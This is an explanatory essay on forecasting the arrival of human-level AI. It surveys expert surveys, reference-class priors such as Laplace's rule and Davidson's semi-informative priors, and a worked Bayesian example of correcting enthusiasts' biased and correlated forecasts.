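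These authors graded their own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, but they concluded that they had been too early and published a spreadsheet that others can check. Their error so far is smaller than the one implied by doubling Kurzweil's waits. Doubling a wait assumes progress at 50% of the forecast pace, while a pace of 65% lengthens waits by about half and a pace of 90% lengthens them by about a ninth.

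The grading covers the least surprising part of the scenario. The pace of progress in test scores and revenue in 2025 can't confirm that AI will take over AI research, or that superintelligence will follow within a year. The scenario has already been wrong about one political development. Its section on mid-2026 has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects, but the authors see no sign of this.

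The forecasters now also say that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. If a deliberate slowdown occurs, anyone who read such a date as a prediction of actual arrival will have expected it too early, even if the forecasters got everything else right.

### Overconfident pessimism

*Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes people who are too sure that a difficult technology is far away. One of its examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Another is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". By 1951 a reactor was generating electricity.

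Wright was building the machine himself, so the planning fallacy should have made his date too early. According to the essay, his date was too late because he was looking closely at a hard problem, couldn't see a solution, and took his own ignorance as evidence that the solution was distant.

The essay's main argument is that scientists who think the future is very hard to predict can't consistently rule out a technology arriving in the next few decades. Its author had met scientists who accepted this difficulty but still stated confidently that some technology was more than fifty years away. Suppose a scientist's median estimate is 50 years, and she is only 80% sure that it is right to within a factor of four. If her estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, she should give a 10% chance to a wait of more than 200 years and a 10% chance to a wait of less than 12.5 years.

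Readers objected that the examples were hand-picked. Pessimists have been right about perpetual motion, and one reader pointed out that there are still no economical flying cars. Calling a group overconfident requires also counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The author accepted this and withdrew the claim that the scientists were overconfident, but still held that they were inconsistent.

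The tournament is a better test than the anecdotes because it also recorded the participants' forecasts on other subjects. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results, but they were as accurate as the experts overall and too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. This suggests that their pessimism, if it was overconfident, was specific to AI rather than about technology in general.

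A commenter on the essay suggested a social cause. Scientists like to appear serious, and wrongly predicting that something will happen makes them look like mere enthusiasts, while wrongly predicting that it won't does little harm to their reputation. If so, sceptics have an incentive to give late dates, just as company leaders have an incentive to give early ones.

One remedy is to imagine that the technology exists in twenty years and explain how it got there, the reverse of listing obstacles. Another is to estimate the early and late ends of a range separately. The essay cites research in which people's 80% confidence ranges contained the truth only 30% to 40% of the time, but nearly 60% of the time when they estimated the two ends separately.

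### From one year to several decades

The enthusiasts in the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, but this does not show that their median date for HLMI, 2030, is about right too. The AI Futures Project mentions this inference but calls it naive. Forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner (slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant), so the same reasoning would also support their later dates.

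Forecasters who expect the same benchmark scores next year can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks track progress towards HLMI. A machine that scores highly on well-defined programming problems may still be unable to manage a research project with millions of lines of code and no clear measure of success.

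When two forecasters predict a year's benchmark results about equally well, those results are weak evidence about whose HLMI date is right. Suppose one forecaster expects HLMI in 2032 and the other in 2060, and someone thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the first gave a 60% chance to the benchmark results that occurred and the second gave 55%, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.55, or 1.09. By Bayes' rule, this raises the probability that the first is right from 50% to only 52%.

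The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations in its tournament data between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero.

A good forecasting record over several years may not last. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored two surveys that asked AI researchers about the same 32 milestones. The 352 experts who answered in 2016 looked excellent by 2023, having predicted six milestones too early and six too late. A similar group surveyed in 2022 predicted nine too late and none too early.

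The lopsided score for 2022 is partly due to timing. The earliest date on that group's list was 2024, so when Alexander scored the predictions in 2023, none could yet have been too early. But the experts did expect many milestones too late. Three of the nine had been reached before the survey, including poker in 2019, which the experts expected in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached five more, which the experts had put four to ten years away.

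The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Alexander suspects that both groups were expressing how hard a task sounded rather than calculating a date. If people say "about six years" for every task of moderate difficulty, their forecasts will be accurate when the task happens to be six years away and far too late when it is three months away.

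More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, which both groups think far more likely, it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91).

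## Choosing a starting estimate that does not depend on enthusiasts

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability. A forecaster who takes hers from an enthusiast's book starts with the optimism she is trying to correct, and one who takes hers from a critic has the opposite problem. She can start instead with facts that don't depend on anyone's hopes, such as how long other ambitious projects took or how long people have worked on AI without finishing. Surveys are a second source, although the people who answer them may be enthusiasts too.

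### How planners add time for optimism

Planners of roads and railways also have to deal with optimistic estimates. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed reference-class forecasting for large construction projects. The planner sets aside the details of the new project, finds a set of finished projects of the same kind (the reference class), and works out how far each one overran. The UK Treasury's guidance on public projects applies the same idea by having planners raise their estimates of cost and duration by a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on the type of project.

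Suppose a city expects a new tram line to take five years. Of 20 finished tram lines, ten overran by no more than 20%, and 16 by no more than 50%. Adding 20% gives six years, which the city has an even chance of meeting. Adding 50% gives seven and a half years, which it has an 80% chance of meeting. The city doesn't need to know why the earlier lines were late, because their overruns already include the effects of the planning fallacy, bad luck and any deliberate understatement.

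No such table exists for advanced AI because nobody has built it yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Failed forecasts give only a minimum for the delay. In a study of early AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes I. J. Good's 1962 guess that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. Good expected a wait of 16 years. By January 2027 the wait will have been about four times as long, and it could end up being five or fifty times as long.

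Applying the uplift used for railways wouldn't solve this. Railway schedules tend to be too short, so the uplift adds time, but many recent AI forecasts predicted milestones later than they happened.

### Seventy years without success

The length of the search so far is some evidence about when it will succeed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values of that chance are equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 / (n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes.

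AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, there will have been 70 failures by January 2027. The chance that the next year also fails is 71/72, the chance for the year after that is 72/73, and so on. Over ten years, nearly everything cancels:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

The rule therefore gives a 12% chance of success within ten years. The chance of failing for m more years is 71 / (71 + m), which falls to one half when m is 71, so the median wait is 71 years.

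Counting calendar years gives 1957, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. A forecaster could count researchers' working years instead. If the next five years include as many working years as the whole past, there will be as many future trials as past ones, and the chance of success in those five years is about 50%. Counting calendar years gives 7% for the same period.

Total effort doubles in five years if it grows by about 15% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, prefers to estimate growth from the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had risen an average of 11.4% a year over two decades. At that rate the total doubles in about six and a half years, so assuming five years is aggressive but not absurd.

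### A less hopeful first year

Tom Davidson points out in his report for Open Philanthropy that Laplace's rule starts out wildly optimistic. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance of succeeding within ten. If each trial is a month, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. After seventy years of failure, the choice between months and years makes much less difference, but the estimate is still too high, because the rule treats past failures as the only reason to doubt success next year. Most people in 1956 would have doubted that success was a year away, even before any attempt had failed.

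Davidson's "semi-informative" priors replace that 50% with an estimate based on other technologies. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much labour and computing went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He uses four reference classes to estimate the chance of success in the first year.

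| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten under way, with less than half of one expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 |
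| Notable mathematical conjectures | How often mathematicians resolve an open one | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most informative, though he notes that a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The last class has the best data but resembles AI the least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

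If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of failing for m more years is:

(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The formula uses Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate. The second column below gives his results, and the last two columns show what the same formula gives after six more years of failure.

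| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | Within ten years of January 2027 | Median wait from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 12% | 8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

The low figures come mostly from the first-year estimate. Seventy years of failure reduce a yearly chance of 1/2 to 1/72, but they reduce 1/300 only to 1/370, because someone who thought the problem that hard already expected decades of failure. In this framework, a sceptic who gives AI almost no chance in the next decade therefore needs not only the field's long record of failure but also good grounds for thinking that, even in 1956, the work would probably take centuries.

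Davidson also counts effort, but he treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, because he thinks progress takes more and more work as a field advances. A doubling of the total is then about 70 trials, whether it happens in 1960 or 2030. At 11.4% annual growth, effort doubled about ten times between 1956 and 2020, so the next doubling adds only about a tenth as many trials as there have already been. The method that produced the 50% figure counts the next doubling as equal to all earlier effort. Davidson's method raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system raises it to 15%.

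He gave each of the three methods a weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

These results date from 2021, so the 8% would be out of date in a forecast made in 2027. The computing estimate depends on guesses about future spending. Davidson's conservative case assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, and his aggressive case assumed $100 billion. The framework also leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do, which Davidson acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. Its estimate is therefore a poor final forecast but a useful starting point, because a forecaster can add that evidence later without counting it twice.

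A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a plain-language summary of the method, called it useless. The commenter argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial" to give a probability to, and that such a probability wouldn't bear on whether later trials succeed. Restating the number avoids part of this problem. A first-year chance of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years, and a reader can judge that claim without picking out a first trial. However, readers may disagree by centuries, which is a harder problem.

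### Should old hype make today's dates later?

Some critics argue that today's AI forecasts should be later because AI researchers have raised false alarms before. To test this argument, Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow subject. He knew of only three predictions of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992.

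Some famous early predictions were also less extreme than they sound. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained plain errors, including getting Alan Turing's first name wrong.

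Researchers at the time were still too optimistic overall. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first two groups, nearly six in ten respondents, gave dates that have now passed.

Muehlhauser guesses that he would have been swept up in the hype if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He admits that he is judging with hindsight, but his guess suggests that good objections were available to anyone who looked.

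In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) said he would discount researchers' claims somewhat, because people tend to be overenthusiastic about their own field, but he thought the history of forecasts gave little reason to discount them further. One bad period, half a century ago, is close to a single data point. It is also better evidence about forecasters than about AI, so someone who takes their starting estimate from Davidson's method has no enthusiasm to correct for in that estimate.

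### What researchers say when asked

In the main series of surveys, AI Impacts asks AI researchers about HLMI and, separately, about the "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | More than 60 years later |
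| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 (published in 2026) | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old when they appeared. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its invitation list.

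The date hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that a separate survey in 2019 also got 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and Grace and colleagues found that the dates for those moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of the 32 moving later. Researchers may have decided that the narrow tasks are a weaker guide to HLMI than they had thought, or answers to the general question may reflect the mood of the year.

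The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI, not 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption" for both questions.

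Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption.

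A smaller change in wording also shifts the forecast. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others gave its probability after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, and nobody knows which wording gets more accurate answers.

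Karnofsky had complained that people answered earlier surveys off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. If he was right, we would expect these differences. The surveys still show that many researchers consider both the 2030s and the next century possible, but the difference between a median of 2042 and one of 2047 deserves little weight.

### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. In spring 2026 its median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance.

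Removing the condition makes the date later, as with the earlier forecaster who put 20% on AI never arriving. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, though this estimate combines the medians of two questions as if one person had given both answers.

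The panel also forecast a different target from HLMI. To count as AGI, a system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it can cost up to five times as much as a person. The forecast date is when most panellists agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is first built.

Critics had also objected to the wording of an earlier LEAP question, which offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. They said even the slow scenario assumed considerable progress, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable answer.

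A looser definition of AGI can bring the estimated date to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In the survey, 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the difference from 2050 is too large to ignore, and much of it probably comes from the definition.

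### Choosing the class chooses the answer

An estimate from a reference class looks more objective than it is, because the arithmetic is objective but someone has to choose the class. Forecasters who want a late date can compare AI with technologies that transformed society, and those who want an early one can count researchers' working years. Davidson acknowledges that these choices are highly subjective, and that he picked his four classes because he could get usable numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant.

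The starting date is just as open to choice. People have always tried to save themselves work, so one could begin the count in 5000 BC. With a first-year chance of 1/100, that cuts the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. Davidson objects that an ancient year brought far less technical progress than a modern one. When he weights each year by its technical progress, the probability rises to 5%.

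Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that people should stop using the phrase "outside view" for such estimates. It originally meant comparing a case with a class of similar past cases, but people now also use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, or distrusting a claim because it sounds strange. The evidence that the original method improves forecasts doesn't automatically support these other methods, but the shared name makes them seem more credible. He recommends that people name the method they are using.

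His advice doesn't settle which reference class is right, but it helps people see which assumptions they disagree about. If a forecaster says "I counted calendar years from 1956 and gave the first year a 1/300 chance," a critic can reply that effort has grown enormously since then. It is hard to argue with a forecaster who says only that "the outside view says AI is far off." A forecaster who can't choose between several reasonable classes should spread her starting estimate widely enough to cover them.

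### An invented forecast for January 2027

In January 2027, an imaginary forecaster, Nora, has to write down a starting estimate for when HLMI will arrive. She sets aside what enthusiasts have published and chooses a median wait of 20 years, or January 2047. She gives a 16% chance to a wait of less than 7 years and a 16% chance to one of more than 54. These figures are only an illustration and don't come from a formula. Her median is later than the researchers' latest date and earlier than the LEAP panel's. She gives HLMI a 24% chance of arriving within ten years, double what Laplace's rule gives when it counts calendar years. Her 8% chance for the next five years is far below the 50% the rule gives when it counts effort.

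Her forecast is a bell curve on a scale of natural logarithms, like the students' guesses about AI, but with a standard deviation of 1. One standard deviation therefore divides or multiplies the wait by e, which is about 2.72:

20 / 2.72 ≈ 7 years

20 × 2.72 ≈ 54 years

| Wait from January 2027 | Chance that HLMI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% |
| 10 years | 24% |
| 20 years | 50% |
| 50 years | 82% |
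| 100 years | 95% |

The curve has a long tail, so her average wait is 33 years even though her median is 20. For simplicity, she assumes HLMI will eventually arrive. Since she looked at the LEAP forecasts before choosing her numbers, her estimate already reflects some of the AI progress up to spring 2026, and she shouldn't count that progress again as new evidence.

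## Correcting a forecast from a source that tends to be early

After Nora has written down her median wait of 20 years for HLMI, an AI enthusiast tells her it will take four. She would lose whatever he knows by ignoring him, but his date also reflects whatever makes enthusiasts' forecasts too early, and she would take that on if she adopted it.

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for an expert's bias, which is to treat the expert as a measuring instrument that may be faulty. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos light, someone who knows this can add two kilos to get the right weight. The method was developed largely for engineering risks, where decision makers often have to rely on experts because data are scarce.

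Shirazi (2009), in *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Judgment in a Bayesian Framework*, traces the approach to Morris's 1974 and 1977 papers. The second, *Combining Expert Judgments*, proves that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probability distribution by her own and rescale the result to add up to one. The proof applies only to a calibrated expert, so Nora has to correct the enthusiast's forecast before combining it with hers.

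### The stated wait and the true wait

Nora assumes that an enthusiast's forecast has three ingredients:

log of stated wait = log of true wait + bias + noise

Enthusiasts' errors have a shared part, the bias, and a part that varies from person to person, the noise. *The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions* (Mosleh and Apostolakis, 1986) includes the same elements in a method applied to earthquake damage: random variation in each estimate, systematic bias, and dependence among the experts.

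She assumes that enthusiasts typically state half the true wait, so the bias is ln 0.5, or −0.69. She isn't sure about the half, so she gives the bias a log spread (a standard deviation on the natural log scale) of 0.4. This puts about two-thirds of her probability on the typical fraction being between a third and three-quarters. The noise in individual forecasts has a log spread of 0.8, so even after a perfect correction for bias, about a third of forecasts would be wrong by more than a factor of 2.2.

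All these numbers are illustrative. The half is one of the corrections suggested for Kurzweil's dates, and his record supports it only loosely. Many recent forecasts of AI test scores were wrong in the other direction, with AI reaching the scores sooner than predicted.

Nora uses logarithms partly because a wait can't be negative. A bell curve over years, with a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, would put a 16% chance on HLMI having arrived before today. Forecasting errors also tend to grow with the length of the wait. Adding ten years to every forecast would turn "six months" into ten and a half years, which seems far too much, and "forty years" into fifty, which may be too little. Doubling the forecasts would instead turn them into one year and eighty years.

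Shirazi measured errors the same way, dividing each expert's estimate by the true value. In 1,922 estimates from many fields, the ratio ranged from 0.0003 to 21.3. Nora's bell curve on a log scale is a lognormal distribution, which ranked last among the nine best-fitting distributions Shirazi lists. Shirazi chose it anyway, largely because it is flexible and easy to use. The Cauchy distribution, which fit second best, allows far more extreme errors, so Nora's model may underestimate how often an expert is wildly wrong.

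### One enthusiast says four years

To combine two bell curves, Nora weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread. Her starting estimate has a log spread of 1.0, so its precision is 1. If she takes the enthusiast at face value, the only source of error is noise, and his forecast has a precision of 1 / 0.8², or 1.56. His share of the total is 1.56 / 2.56 = 61%, and hers is 39%:

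0.39 × ln 20 + 0.61 × ln 4 ≈ 2.01

e^2.01 ≈ 7.5 years

Correcting the forecast takes two steps. She divides four years by one half, so "four" now means eight. She then adds the variance of the bias to the variance of the noise, because either could make eight years wrong:

0.4² + 0.8² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80

The corrected forecast has a precision of 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, which gives it 56% of the weight:

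0.44 × ln 20 + 0.56 × ln 8 ≈ 2.49

e^2.49 ≈ 12 years

The total precision is now 2.25, so the log spread is 1 / √2.25, or 0.67. Nora thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the wait will be between 6 and 23 years.

If she had known that enthusiasts state exactly half the true wait, her median would have been 11.4 years and her log spread 0.62. Because she is unsure about the bias, her spread is wider and her median stays closer to her starting estimate.

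So far Nora has ignored how confident the enthusiast sounded. Suppose he adds that he is two-thirds sure the wait will be between 3 and 5.4 years, which is a log spread of 0.3. If she doubles his date but accepts that spread, her median falls to 8.6 years. Correcting an overconfident forecaster's dates is therefore not enough, because his spread needs correcting too. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) treats the two faults separately, with one term for an expert's bias and a "calibration coefficient" that makes an overconfident expert's probabilities less extreme. Nora's 0.8 has a similar effect, because it reflects how far she thinks such forecasts miss, whatever the forecaster claims.

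Nora's calculation also assumes that the enthusiast's errors are unrelated to her own. This is doubtful, because her starting estimate already reflects AI progress up to spring 2026, and his four-year forecast probably rests on much of the same progress. Clemen studied this problem in his 1987 paper *Combining Overlapping Information*. To allow roughly for the overlap, Nora could halve the precision of the corrected forecast, which would move her median from 12 years to 14, though this example keeps the 12-year figure.

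### Ten enthusiasts say four years

Suppose Nora hears ten enthusiasts instead of one, and they all say four years. If she treats their forecasts as unbiased and independent, their precisions add up to 15.6, compared with 1 for her starting estimate, and her median drops to 4.4 years.

If the ten share a bias, averaging their forecasts reduces only the noise. The variance of the noise falls from 0.64 to 0.064, but the variance of the bias stays at 0.16. The average forecast, corrected to eight years, therefore has a variance of 0.224 and a precision of 4.46. Combining it with her starting estimate gives a median of 9.5 years.

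| What Nora hears and assumes | Median wait | Log spread | Chance of HLMI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 years | 1.00 | 24% |
| One enthusiast, taken at face value | 7.5 years | 0.62 | 68% |
| One enthusiast, corrected | 12 years | 0.67 | 39% |
| Ten enthusiasts, assumed unbiased and independent | 4.4 years | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| Ten enthusiasts, with a shared bias | 9.5 years | 0.43 | 55% |

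If she used the fourth row, she would be almost certain of HLMI by 2037 based on the forecasts of ten people who may all be wrong for the same reason. If she includes the shared bias, even an unlimited number of enthusiasts saying "four years" could lower her median only to 9.1 years, because adding more forecasts doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached the same conclusion about experts, whose opinions he described as typically highly correlated. *Odds Law* (2026), which studies how groups solve problems reliably, gives a formula for the equivalent number:

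equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

In Nora's model, the correlation between two enthusiasts' errors is the shared variance divided by the total, 0.16 / 0.80, or 0.2. Ten enthusiasts therefore provide as much information as 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones, and no number of them provides more than five independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

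The result depends heavily on how much of the error the enthusiasts share. If Nora gives the bias a log spread of 0.2 instead of 0.4, ten enthusiasts move her estimate to 8.7 years. With a log spread of 0.8, they move it only to 11.7 years. Winkler found the same sensitivity in a model of this type in his 1981 paper *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*.

Shirazi's simulations suggest that dependence between experts can reduce accuracy less than this. Combining experts' estimates cut the error by about 80% when the correlation between experts was 0.25 and by about 70% when it was 0.75. Much of that improvement may have come from correcting the experts' estimates rather than from adding experts, since increasing the panel from three to ten made little difference to how many estimates improved.

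### Ten people who agree too well

Nora should also be suspicious that all ten gave the same number. With noise of 0.8, ten independent enthusiasts whose typical answer was four years would usually give answers ranging from about one to fourteen years. Exact agreement suggests that they share much of the noise, perhaps because they read the same essay. If nine of them repeated the first, the ten forecasts count as one, and her median should go back to 12 years.

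*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which letting people see one another's answers made their predictions more correlated and could make the crowd less accurate. Keeping forecasters apart doesn't guarantee independence. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that formal methods for questioning experts usually give all of them the same evidence beforehand, which makes it hard to defend treating their answers as independent. According to *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), the bias that comes from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows.

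Strangers can also make the same mistake because they use the same AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes forecasters who each consult the same system privately. Ten such people could truthfully tell Nora that they had never spoken to one another, but their forecasts could still come mostly from that system.

She should therefore ask each enthusiast how they arrived at four years before counting how many of them agree. Two people who used different data and methods may be more informative than ten who cite the same chart.

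### Learning the bias from a record

Nora assumed that enthusiasts state half the true wait, but she can check this against forecasts that have already come due. Each one gives a reading of the bias, because the stated wait divided by the actual wait shows how early or late the forecaster was. Here is an invented record of four AI milestones:

| Milestone | Stated wait | Actual wait | Stated ÷ actual |
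|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years | 0.50 |
| B | 2 years | 2 years | 1.00 |
| C | 4 years | 3 years | 1.33 |
| D | 6 years | 4 years | 1.50 |

The four ratios multiply to 1, so on a log scale these forecasts were neither early nor late on average. The variance of a single reading is 0.64, and the variance of Nora's assumption about the bias is 0.16, so her assumption carries as much weight as the four readings together. Her new estimate is therefore halfway, on the log scale, between her assumed ratio of one half and the observed average of one. She now thinks enthusiasts state about 71% of the true wait, and the standard deviation of her estimate on the log scale has fallen from 0.40 to 0.28.

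She would now read one enthusiast's "four years" as 4 / 0.71, or 5.7 years, which would move her median from 20 years to 9.6 instead of 12. Four forecasts are enough to change her correction, but not to overturn her assumption. The forecasts should count for less if all four milestones depended on the same advance in language models.

She also has to include overdue forecasts. Suppose the enthusiast gave a fifth milestone two years, and five years later it still hasn't happened. Its ratio is at most 0.4, and that limit will keep falling until the milestone arrives. If she left it out because the actual wait is unknown, she would drop the forecast that was most clearly too early.

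The bias may also depend on how long the true wait is. In *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020), six fisheries experts judged how depleted various fish stocks were. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could estimate each expert's bias. The experts tended to overestimate stocks that were badly depleted and underestimate those that were healthy, so applying the same correction to every estimate would have made some of them worse. The researchers instead let the correction vary with the true value and from one expert to another, and got better results than with the uncorrected estimates.

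An enthusiast might likewise be accurate about milestones two years away but far too early about those twenty years away. The milestones in Nora's record took two to six years to arrive, so applying that record to HLMI assumes that the bias stays the same over longer periods.

### If the bias is zero, or points the other way

Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so Nora should know how much her result depends on using one half as the typical size of the bias. The table changes only that typical size and keeps the log spread of the bias at 0.4.

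| Typical forecast from this source | Meaning of "four years" | Median after one forecast | Median after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true wait | 8 years | 12 years | 9.5 years |
| The true wait | 4 years | 8.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Twice the true wait | 2 years | 5.6 years | 3.0 years |

The second row differs from the 7.5 years that came from taking the enthusiast at face value, because Nora is still unsure whether the bias is exactly zero. The third row would suit a source whose forecasts tend to be late, such as a panel that keeps underestimating AI. The same equation corrects those forecasts, with the sign of the bias reversed.

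Getting the shared bias right matters proportionally more when there are many forecasts, because less noise is left to obscure a mistake. The first row's median is a little over twice as long as the third row's after one forecast, and more than three times as long after ten.

An enthusiast's forecast, once corrected, can also unexpectedly move Nora's median later. If enthusiasts state half the true wait, one who says "ten years" leaves her median at exactly 20. One who says "30 years" has a corrected forecast of 60, which should raise her median to about 37 years, even though the date he named is well within the lifetime of many people alive today.

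### Misusing the discount

The easiest mistake is to apply the discount twice. After Nora has corrected the enthusiast's forecast and reached a median of 12 years, a friend reminds her that enthusiasts are always early, so she doubles it to 24. Her median was 20 years before she heard the forecast, which should have made it earlier, but the second discount has made it four years later.

Double discounting is harder to notice when the forecaster made the first correction. Kokotajlo, for example, starts from a lower speedup than Anthropic employees report because he thinks they probably overestimate it. Someone who then moves his date later to allow for the employees' optimism is correcting the same error again. Nora should find out what a forecaster has already corrected for, and estimate the remaining bias from forecasts made in the same way.

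A second mistake is to keep applying the group's discount to someone whose own record is good, because that record is better evidence than his membership in the group. Suppose an enthusiast has 12 resolved forecasts on comparable questions, and they were neither early nor late on average. Those forecasts outweigh Nora's assumption by three to one, so she should expect him to state about 84% of the true wait. She should then read his "four years" as 4.8 years instead of eight, which moves her median to 8.5 years.

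*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) sorts experts into groups, for instance by how much expertise they claim, and estimates one bias for each group. Perälä and colleagues estimate a separate bias for each person, which requires more data. Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* warns that this often gives one expert all the weight.

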